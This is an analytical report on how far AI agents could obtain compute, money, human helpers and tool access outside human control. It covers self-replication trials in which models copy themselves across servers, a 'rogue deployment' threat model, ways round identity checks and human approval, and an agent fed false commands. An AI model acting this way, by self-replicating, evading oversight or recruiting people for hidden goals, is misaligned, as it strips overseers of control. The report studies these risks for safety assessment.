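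Air and colleagues exclude refusals from the rates they report, which is reasonable for measuring what a model is able to do. The last column includes refusals, which makes a big difference for GPT-5.4 because it refused in 46 of 82 runs.

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, but the targets were easy. Each server had one deliberate flaw, no further defences, and processors powerful enough to run the model, which most web servers don't have. The Claude and GPT agents also installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than copies of themselves, because they don't have access to their own weights. An agent built on a closed model would first have to get the weights out of its developer's systems, one of the steps models struggled with in RepliBench. It could instead move only the surrounding program and keep sending requests to the developer's servers, but the developer could still cut it off.

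Models with downloadable weights don't have this obstacle. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on a single server-grade processor, installed a working copy of itself in 16 of the 48 runs in which it didn't refuse. In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started it on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the next copy reached India, 2 hours and 41 minutes after the start and without human help. The demonstration was one successful chain against prepared targets. When the researchers left a larger Qwen model to start its own successor in the laboratory, it produced a working copy in 2 of 32 runs.

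These results matter for any argument that relies on companies checking their customers, because a cloud provider's identity check doesn't stop an agent from using a machine it has broken into. Preventing that depends on whether the machine's owner has fixed the security flaw and whether they notice that someone else is using their expensive processor.

Agents that work inside AI companies may not need to break in anywhere to get powerful computers, because they already use them for their work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed such agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. However, in June 2026, METR still considered limited capability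 more important than alignment in preventing a catastrophic loss of control from current models.

Anthropic and OpenAI now give replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's policy once used autonomous replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version dropped it. OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer delays a release. The overall ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) are for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. It seems strange to give replication less weight now, when the Palisade scores have risen so fast, although a cybersecurity rating covers part of what those agents did.

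### Earning a living

Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents can support themselves by honest work over long periods. They cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark of freelance-style projects such as 3D modelling and architectural design. A leading agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a good deal since, so current ones would probably complete more.

However, an agent doesn't have to be a good architect to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues also cite an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. Running that model around the clock would cost about $168 a week, leaving about $32 for tools, fees and mistakes. The two figures come from different systems, so they don't show that any agent has broken even, but they suggest that an agent could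 make a small profit or a small loss. Qu and colleagues note that researchers lack good benchmarks for measuring an agent's earnings and costs together.

Crime is another source of income, and Kinniment and colleagues deliberately included it in their definition. A system that steals money doesn't need to satisfy a client.

### Where services ask for identity

*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) explains that money in ordinary currencies generally has to pass through financial institutions such as banks, which can monitor transactions, halt them and freeze accounts. In the United States, "know your customer" rules require these institutions to identify their customers, which lets them block dangerous ones. Regulators often impose similar requirements on cryptocurrency exchanges and companies that hold cryptocurrency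 for customers.

Identity checks are useful against a rogue AI because a single check can hinder many plans. Without a bank account, an agent has trouble receiving wages, renting servers from a provider that requires a bank card, or paying people to do physical work. The check also leaves a name that investigators can follow up, so the agent risks being caught as well as being refused an account.

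But an identity check shows only who opened an account, and a different person or program may be using it. The furniture buyer's office agent never has to pass the bank's check, because it uses the firm's existing account. Nor does any other agent whose owner gives it a login. Identity checks therefore mainly hinder a system that has lost its sponsor and not found another, and they don't stop an agent from misusing an account it was given.

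### What cryptocurrency changes

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin replaces a bank's records with a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Whoever holds the secret key to an address can spend the money there, and creating an address requires no application or name. The agents tested in 2023 failed at the Bitcoin task because they couldn't get the software to work, not because an institution turned them down. Two years later, in RepliBench, models could operate the software.

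Marino and Juels argue that access to cryptocurrency removes several ways of stopping an agent. No bank can freeze the account, nobody can reverse a payment, and the ledger shows addresses and amounts but not who controls the addresses. They would count such access as a dangerous capability in its own right.

An agent with an empty wallet can't buy anything until it earns, steals or receives money. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Terminal of Truths that had a novelty token in its wallet and, by promoting the token, raised the value of its holding to over $1 million. But people had given it the wallet and the tokens, and a holding of a novelty token can be hard to sell at its nominal price.

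Irreversible payments are also a danger to the agent. Marino and Juels mention one agent that tried to send $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000, and another that lost $100,000 to an attacker who had fed it false commands. A firm can at least ask for the money back after a mistaken bank transfer, but an agent that depends on a cryptocurrency wallet could lose all its money through one misplaced digit.

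Exchanges can still ask for proof of identity before converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar, can freeze particular holdings. Marino and Juels warn that these controls have limits and that some services enforce them poorly. Qu and colleagues report that some cloud and AI services accept cryptocurrency directly, so an agent may also have less need to convert it than before. Cryptocurrency therefore makes it easier to hold money without passing an identity check, but any supplier can still require its customers to identify themselves.

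Marino and Juels also suggest that developers test models for these skills before release, and that fraud-detection systems search the public ledger for patterns typical of agents. They propose building off switches into smart contracts, which are programs that run on the ledger and that even their creators normally can't alter.

### Registering agents

Most identity systems have no way to record that a customer is an AI agent acting for somebody. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose one with four parts:

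- a fingerprint of the model, which changes if anyone alters the model or swaps it for another
- a record of how the agent normally behaves, so that a service can notice when it starts behaving differently
- a cryptographic identifier, which lets the agent prove that a message comes from it
- a delegation, which ties the agent's actions to a responsible person and expires after a set time.

Under this scheme, the office agent would show the bank a delegation in which a named employee allows it to pay known suppliers up to €2,000 until Friday. The bank could then enforce the limit itself and would know whom to ask about a strange request.

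Ramil and colleagues compare their scheme with several others. The LOKA Protocol relies on reputation and voting, which they think is too slow when a single bad transaction can empty a fund. A framework by Huang and colleagues records which model an agent uses but depends on outside certifiers to vouch for it. SPIFFE, an existing industry standard, identifies the running machine or container but not the model inside it.

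The delegation looks like the most useful part against a rogue system, because a responsible person is harder to find than an identifier. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can copy models and register valid identifiers at almost no cost, so requiring an identifier alone would keep nobody out. But a delegation would limit only agents that declare themselves. An agent that logs in with a person's ordinary password looks like that person, and a service would have to tell the two apart before it could ask for a delegation. The scheme would also need wide adoption to make much difference, because an unregistered agent can use any service that doesn't ask for one.

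## Experiments on getting people to act for an AI system

An agent that can't pass an identity check could ask somebody with a passport to open the account. Human helpers would give an AI its widest range of action, since the same person can sign a lease, post a parcel or work in a laboratory. That is why several writers expect a rogue system to act through people. The person has to agree to help and then succeed at the task. Researchers have studied these two steps in separate trials, with different models and very different participants.

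### Changing opinions and raising donations

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human, without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

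| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Further points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They chose the policies, spent an average of eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They improved by one point, which could be due to chance.

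Slowing the AI down did more to reduce its lead over the debaters than coaching them did. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' pace, about 51 words per message and a minute and a half per reply, it only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation at that pace, compared with about 37 at full speed. Much of its lead therefore seems to come from how fast it writes, and it might lose that lead on the telephone, where people can't take in 300 words at a glance.

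In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed against 18 canvassers to raise money for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from Appco UK, a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. After a chat of about ten minutes, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. In results published in June 2026, the AI raised the average gift by 17.2 pence over the control group, compared with 6.4 pence for the canvassers.

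Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. That ratio is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the canvassers' effect runs from zero to 12.8 pence. The difference between the two effects, 10.8 pence with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1, is much more certain. For recruitment, though, the number of people who say yes matters more than how much each one gives. The AI persuaded about six more people in every hundred to give something than the canvassers did.

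This is still very different from helping a rogue AI. The participants made one donation to a famous charity, using part of a bonus they had just received. They risked nothing, and nobody asked them to keep it secret. Even ordinary fundraisers ask for more. The canvassing team had previously raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each.

The effect also faded. In September 2026, typically four and a half months after the conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants in the donation experiment another £1 and could no longer detect a difference. The changes in opinion from the earlier experiments had also shrunk substantially, whether an AI or a human had done the persuading. A single conversation would probably not keep someone working for a rogue AI for months. But the AI could talk to its helper every day, and these experiments don't show whether the persuasive effect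 would then grow or fade.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The first experiment also included a rough measure of effort, in which participants could earn money for the campaign by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. Talking to the AI added only 2.3 clicks on average, and this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition about child poverty.

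Beating world champions in argument is also weak evidence that an AI system can get people to act. Across 15 combinations of model and method in the petition experiments, how much a combination changed opinions was almost unrelated to how many signatures it produced (correlation 0.05). Supplying facts was the most effective method for changing opinions but the least effective for getting signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effects on action were concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so an AI system would probably get more help by looking for sympathisers than by trying to convert opponents.

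Even if very few people would agree to help, an AI system that can write to many people and survive the complaints may find someone who will. Suppose, using invented rates, that one person in 10,000 would agree to a dubious request from a stranger and one in 1,000 would report it. A system that wrote to 30,000 people would have a 95% chance of finding at least one helper and would set off about 30 reports. It might well survive those reports, because a strange request by email looks much like an ordinary scam. It would also need accounts that could send 30,000 messages before the email provider closed them.

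### Whether a willing novice can do the work

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help people with unfamiliar physical work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on five biology tasks that have both beneficial and dangerous uses. The researchers gave them an equipped laboratory and told them what to achieve, but not how. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might otherwise have blocked their answers.

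Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without models (6.6%). The number who finished differs by only one person, which doesn't suggest that the models made people worse at the tasks.

The trial also doesn't establish that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but the tasks proved far harder. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. An unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks suggests that someone with a model is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, a range from a moderate hindrance to more than double the chance of success. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and led at 21 of the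 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, and those with models rated them less helpful at the end than near the beginning. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for some tasks but often made technical mistakes in others. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question.

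The trial only indirectly tests an AI that directs people, because the participants had the goal and asked the model for help when they wanted it. A rogue system would be pursuing its own goal and supervising the people who helped it. In the trial, 40% of participants who had a model never uploaded a photograph. A supervising system could insist on photographs, check each step and follow up with helpers who stopped responding, which might raise the success rate.

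But the participants also had advantages that a secret helper would lack. The researchers paid them, let them work openly, and supplied the materials and the laboratory. Even with good supervision, a novice working in secret would first have to find a laboratory. The researchers also tested the tasks separately, so nobody had to complete a whole project.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario, the AI needs only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. Given the trial's result, this plan would most likely fail if the assistants were beginners and the AI were no better than the models of mid-2025. But Yudkowsky and Soares had a superintelligent system in mind, which the trial can't test.

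### A story in the park and a parade that never came

Yudkowsky and Soares cite two real events on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as early examples of AI systems physically coordinating groups of people. Participants in both events describe something less impressive.

One experiment was a storytelling event in San Francisco on 18 June 2025. AI Digest, which runs a public project called the AI Village, had let four AI agents choose a goal, and they decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people came. The agents wrote an interactive story and made the slides, the sign-up form and the Twitter advertisements.

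People did much of the rest of the work. The agents' search for a venue produced only eight emails and no booking, and by day 20 the staff had asked them to choose a park instead. The staff also provided someone to film the event. Visitors to the agents' chat room offered to make phone calls and coached the agents through CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. One agent had invented a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents kept looking for it for four days even though visitors repeatedly told them it did not exist.

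Larissa Schiavo, who had answered one of the agents' posts the day before, read the story aloud. She writes in *Primary Hope* that she was curious and free that evening, and that she wanted to set an example of treating harmless requests from AI agents in good faith. At the time she worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems might be conscious. She brought a laptop and a satellite internet connection, counted the audience's votes on the plot and asked the agents to fix the slides when the story stopped making sense. The audience was mostly people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses. The agents tried to thank her with a pizza but couldn't order one without a credit card.

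The agents got a stranger to give up an evening without pay, but she came because it was a public experiment with AI agents and sounded like fun. An agent that had to hide that it was an AI, or what its goals were, could not have attracted her this way.

AI Digest repeated the exercise in June 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. *Organise an event!* (AI Digest, 2026) warns that an AI model wrote its summary, which may contain errors. This time the agents had a budget of $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's help. She suggested two venues, signed the rental agreement, did the shopping and tested the equipment. The agents produced far more material than their predecessors, including working software for the guests. More than 70 people signed up, partly because of AI Digest's own newsletter, but only 15 came, or about one in five.

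The second event comes closest of these cases to an agent hiring somebody. The agents gave Schiavo instructions and decided what to buy. But AI Digest had found her, provided the money and given her the right to object to any request, so the event provides little evidence about whether an agent could recruit and pay a worker without help.

Yudkowsky and Soares's other example is a Halloween parade in Dublin that nobody had organised. Crowds lined O'Connell Street for it on 31 October 2024 after a website in Pakistan listed it. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the listing to a language model, and Euronews (2024) also called it an AI-generated fiction. In The Irish Times' *We are highly embarrassed* (2024), the website's owner, Nazir Ali, said instead that one of his staff had found details of an earlier parade, assumed it would happen again and copied them. BBC News' *Website owner says Dublin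 Halloween parade listing a 'mistake'* gives a similar account, in which a writer had reused an old listing. Neither article mentions AI.

Ali may have left something out, and a writer could have used a chatbot without telling him. Even so, people ran the website, and other people spread the news on TikTok and Instagram. No AI agent had a goal, published anything or contacted anybody. The case is better evidence that it takes little to draw a crowd, which BBC News put in the hundreds and The Irish Times in the thousands. A rogue system with a website could presumably post a false listing too. The crowd briefly stopped the trams, which might help somebody who wanted a distraction. But people had come to watch a free parade, and they started to leave once the police and others told them there wasn't one.

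*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a more troubling case, in which large numbers of users protested when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, although the model had not asked them to. Complaining about the loss of a product is legal and easy, so this too falls well short of dangerous help. But some users had presumably grown attached to the model over many conversations, and a trial with a ten-minute chat would miss that kind of influence.

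### Errands, experts and newer models

The chance that a request to one person succeeds is the chance that the person agrees, multiplied by the chance that somebody who has agreed can finish the task:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{agrees}) \times P(\text{finishes} \mid \text{agrees}).$$

The trials don't give both numbers for any one task. Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people agreed to do things anybody can do, while Hong and colleagues measured how well people carried out tasks after agreeing to take part in a legitimate study. Still, the formula shows why difficult work is much harder to delegate in secret. If a novice has a 5% chance of finishing, a system needs 20 novices for a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If each novice also has a 5% chance of telling the authorities, the chance that at least one does is also 64%. For a task that almost anybody can do, one helper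 is enough, and the chance of being reported stays at 5%.

Many useful tasks, such as posting a parcel, renting a server or collecting a key, take little skill, and a helper who receives a normal fee has no obvious reason to be suspicious. The human allies Holden Karnofsky describes, who rent servers in their own names, would mostly be doing errands like these. Neither trial tested paid errands, but a system would hardly need to be exceptionally persuasive to get them done. It would need money and a way to pay. The agents in the park had neither, so they couldn't buy a pizza.

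With experts as helpers, execution would be much less of a problem, but getting them to agree would become the harder part. A trained technician can spot a model's mistakes and needs less help from it. Hong and colleagues think this may be why other studies have found AI models useful to trained researchers. But experts are fewer, have careers to lose and are more likely to recognise a dangerous project, as Timothy B. Lee expects of skilled workers in a secret weapons factory. The persuasion trial offers weak evidence that knowledge gives some protection. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points with participants who knew relatively little about the policy and 5.4 with those who knew more. That difference is small and concerns opinions about public policy, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

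Newer models would probably change the laboratory result more than the persuasion result, because the laboratory trial used models from the summer of 2025, while the persuasion trial included models released in 2026. A model that made fewer technical mistakes would help novices most where they couldn't catch the mistakes themselves. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case for later systems. However, some of the difficulty was manual skill, and better text answers may not help much with that, though guidance through a live camera might.

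Persuasion may have less room for the same kind of improvement, because the AI's advantage came largely from writing more, and its replies already averaged nearly 300 words. Outside a paid study, most people would not read a stranger's messages for 14 minutes. In both of their studies, Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit AI persuasion more than the quality of the arguments will. A cleverer model with the same number of accounts can't write to more people, though it may choose them better.

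## What published tools show about the channels agents are given

An agent doesn't need to recruit anybody for work it can do with its own tools. Some argue that people will give agents these tools because the tools make agents more useful. Published tools offer a way to check this claim.

Since November 2024, developers have had a common standard for connecting agents to services, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). To let agents use a calendar, for example, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers one or more tools, such as one that lists appointments and one that adds them. Anybody whose agent supports the standard can install the server. Many developers publish their servers, so researchers can count them.

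Stein collected 73,338 candidate servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and the registry Smithery. Removing duplicates, projects that no user had starred, and entries that weren't working servers with described tools left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it or make plans, and action tools change something outside the agent. Human reviewers who independently labelled a sample agreed with the model 81% of the time.

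### More reading tools published, more action tools installed

| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 51% | 32% |
| Reasoning | 13% | 3% |
| Action | 36% | 65% |

Half of the published tools only read data, but tools that take actions rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of public tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000, and monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 to 14 million. About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States, although the registry that records locations mainly serves Western developers.

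The 65% reflects which tools people installed, not how often agents used them to change something. Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has twenty tools that click and type and five that read, one download adds twenty uses to the action count, even if the agent only ever reads. Download figures also exist for only 3,854 of the servers. They leave out companies' private tools and most of the ready-made connections inside chat products, so they may mainly reflect what developers are trying out.

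Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. On NPM, one of the two registries that supplied the data, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so a few popular browser-control servers could have produced much of the shift. The action share rose even more among servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%, but those servers make up more than half of all downloads, so their rise barely counts as independent confirmation. The upward trend seems believable, but the exact percentages should be given little weight.

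Most of these tools also don't create new ways to affect the world. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an earlier finding that 92% of MCP tools are bare wrappers around interfaces that services already offered to other software. The calendar company already let programs add appointments, and the new tool lets a model choose which ones. Any checks the company applies to such requests still apply when an agent makes them.

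### Why a general tool widens the action space more

Stein also separates narrow tools, which work in one constrained environment, from general tools, which give access to much less constrained ones, such as the web or a whole computer. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase has a narrow tool that sends cryptocurrency. Desktop Commander is a general tool that lets an agent run any command on a computer, read and write files, and control the mouse and keyboard.

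A narrow tool limits an agent to actions its developer chose in advance. An agent with the Coinbase tool can choose the amount and recipient of a transfer, but it can't use the tool to delete a file. Desktop Commander lets an agent do whatever the computer's programs, files and logins allow, which includes sending cryptocurrency if the key to a wallet is on the disk. If the owner installs an accounting program, the agent can use that too, even though nobody has changed its tools.

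General tools make up 14% of published tools but 45% of downloads, and their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% over the period. Action tools, which can change something, were included in 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers. The great majority of perception tools remained narrow. A typical one searches Ticketmaster for tickets, and far fewer search the whole web, as the DuckDuckGo tool does. These figures are less certain than those for action tools, because reviewers agreed with the model's labels only 72% of the time and often disagreed with one another.

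A tool that allows a wider range of actions is not always more dangerous. Desktop Commander can do very little damage in an empty sandbox without credentials, while a single call to the Coinbase tool could send a large sum to the wrong address. General tools are harder to control, though. An owner who blocks the Coinbase tool knows exactly what the agent has lost, but blocking the browser to prevent malware downloads also stops the agent from downloading files it needs for its work.

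As Stein points out, Claude Code's settings allow or block particular narrow tools, while the user has to review riskier general ones, such as fetching data from websites. Reviewing these becomes laborious as people use them more. Stein suggests that future permissions could depend on what the agent is using the tool for, and that large transfers or legal registrations could require a person to authenticate. To enforce this, software would have to recognise a large transfer from a series of clicks, which is harder than reading the amount in a call to a payment function.

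### What the tools are for

Software development and other computing work account for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. Developers are probably overrepresented in the downloads, but computing tools also made up about 80% of uses on Smithery, whose figures include remotely hosted servers. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of tools and 5% of downloads.

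To estimate the stakes, Stein matched each tool to a task in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which includes workers' ratings of how much their decisions affect other people, or their employer's reputation and money. Most action tools support occupations in the middle of that scale, such as computer systems administration. Finance has many more tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern. A few tools in other fields manage medication, file taxes or navigate drones. Even in high-stakes occupations, tools usually handle the less consequential tasks. For example, medical tools process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

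These ratings describe occupations, not the worst thing a tool could do, and the method assigns each tool only one task. A tool that controls the mouse could administer a server or empty a bank account, but the method would probably classify it as computing work with medium stakes. So the finding that most action tools serve medium-stakes tasks is more reassuring about narrow tools than about general ones, and people are installing more of the general ones.

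As part of a trial with UK financial authorities, Stein counted servers that can execute payments and found 47 in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold increase, but the number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period. Developers have made payment tools widely available, but they don't seem to have favoured them over other tools. Stein did see a trend towards direct cryptocurrency payments, which avoid several of the controls that banks apply.

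### Tools that AI helps to write

Agents increasingly help build the tools that other agents use. Stein looked for signs of AI assistance in the first month of each server's development history and found them in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code was by far the most common assistant.

A server counted if it had even one sign of AI use, such as a settings file for a coding agent or a label naming the agent as co-author, so the 62% includes servers that people wrote mostly by themselves. The method also misses code that a developer copied from a chat window. Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 projects. It flagged 85, and the main method had caught only 24 of those. Some of the rise may also come from developers switching from chatbots to coding agents, because only the agents add co-author labels automatically.

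AI assistance makes new channels easier to create, since the number of tools depends less on how many hours programmers have. But writing a tool doesn't give an agent access to anything until somebody installs it and, for most services, supplies a credential. An agent that can run code may be able to write its own tool when it needs one instead of using a published one. Stein warns that if agents start doing this routinely, counting public tools will no longer reveal much. An owner's list of approved tools would also matter less than the credentials and networks the agent can reach.

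### What developers disclose about finished agents

Published tools are components, and most customers buy a finished agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Twenty support MCP. The agents' channels vary with their purpose. Many business agents update customer records, coding agents edit files and run commands, and browser agents click and type on web pages.

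Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Only nine agents had documented sandboxing or similar isolation. The gaps were largest for business agents, with 66% of entries empty, compared with 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories.

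Four agents had a system card (a developer's report on risks and tests) that covered the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the 30 agents had the highest levels of autonomy, and of those 13, only these four had any published safety evaluation of the agent. A report on the underlying model is a poor substitute because it doesn't cover the channels the product adds.

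A lack of published information doesn't prove that an agent lacks safeguards. Staufer and colleagues relied on public sources and ran no tests, so a company that tests thoroughly in private would look the same as one that doesn't test. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four agents. In the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety. Customers can easily learn which channels an agent has, but often can't learn what would stop it from misusing them.

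Website owners face a similar difficulty because they often can't tell which visitors are agents. Six of the 30 agents present themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically so that a site can verify where they came from. A shop that wanted to let agents browse but not buy would often be unable to enforce that rule.

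### Who sets the limit

Two products in the Index run on models from the same company but have very different channels. HubSpot's Breeze agents use only OpenAI models and work mainly with a business's internal databases and tools. OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent operates a browser on a virtual computer and can act on outside websites. Breeze has less reach mainly because HubSpot designed it that way, not because OpenAI's models can't use a browser.

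The people who build these products also decide how much an agent may do without asking. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect models to MCP tools and found that 77% let the user enable or disable servers or tools, 37% could hold a tool call until a person approved it, and 20% did neither. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 32 of 41 open-source applications and developer kits had no approval step by default, although many of the kits let a developer add one.

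So the limit on current agents is largely a choice by the people who deploy them. That partly supports Timothy B. Lee's view that people can keep AI systems away from dangerous equipment, since nobody has to connect a language model to a power station. But it also means that the limit is only as reliable as the many people who maintain it. The tool's author, the application's developer and the business that uses it may each assume that another has added the checks. Staufer and colleagues describe this problem in HubSpot's Breeze, where the company can't foresee every use and its customers can't inspect the model.

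The channels people give agents also depend on what models can do. Few businesses would have wanted a browser agent in 2023, when one of the tested agents kept clicking the wrong part of a sign-up page. The shift to general tools probably reflects both better models and more willing customers, though Stein's data can't separate the two. If better models are part of the cause, people will tend to give the most capable systems broader access first.

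With a general tool, the owner also gives up much of the choice over what the agent can do. If the office agent has a browser logged in to the bank, the largest payment it can make depends on the bank's limits and the account balance instead of the firm's €2,000 cap.

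## Experiments and usage data on human approval

An owner can keep some control over an agent that has a general tool by requiring a person to approve each action. Until August 2026, Claude Code required approval by default before running commands or changing files.

Approval limits an agent only if several things go right. The program has to ask about the dangerous action, and the request has to show what the action would do. The person then has to understand the request, take the time to think about it, and be willing to refuse even if that holds up the work. The chance of stopping a dangerous action is therefore

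$$P(\text{stopped}) = P(\text{asked}) \times P(\text{refused} \mid \text{asked}).$$

If every action needs approval, a person is always asked. But that person may also become less likely to refuse, because of a loss of attention that security researchers call approval fatigue.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people refuse dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through the session, each tester saw one permission request that showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command never ran.

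Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a classifier that uses an AI model to allow or block each action. The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier blocked 89%. Anthropic reports the totals and the number of commands that only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
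| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught few of the classifier's mistakes, refusing only 6 of the 116 commands it let through (about 5%). Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%).

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. This looks like approval fatigue, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't be the main explanation for the low overall refusal rate, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even at the start.

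The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose company's database was at risk. They may also have been more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it run for hours without stopping. The company doesn't list the commands it used. It also doesn't say how many harmless requests the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

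### What people approve at work

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to the same announcement. If 99 requests in 100 are harmless, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The experiment is much better evidence, because the researchers knew which requests were dangerous.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But someone may reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how often people notice danger.

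Independent surveys also suggest that many people don't look closely at the individual actions they approve. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

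The survey answers are self-reported, and the experiment suggests that people may overstate how carefully they read. Nearly half of those surveyed said they read carefully, while fewer than one tester in seven refused a dangerous command. The two groups were different people doing different work, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code don't seem to be much more careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code, so reviewing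 the code afterwards won't necessarily reveal the damage.

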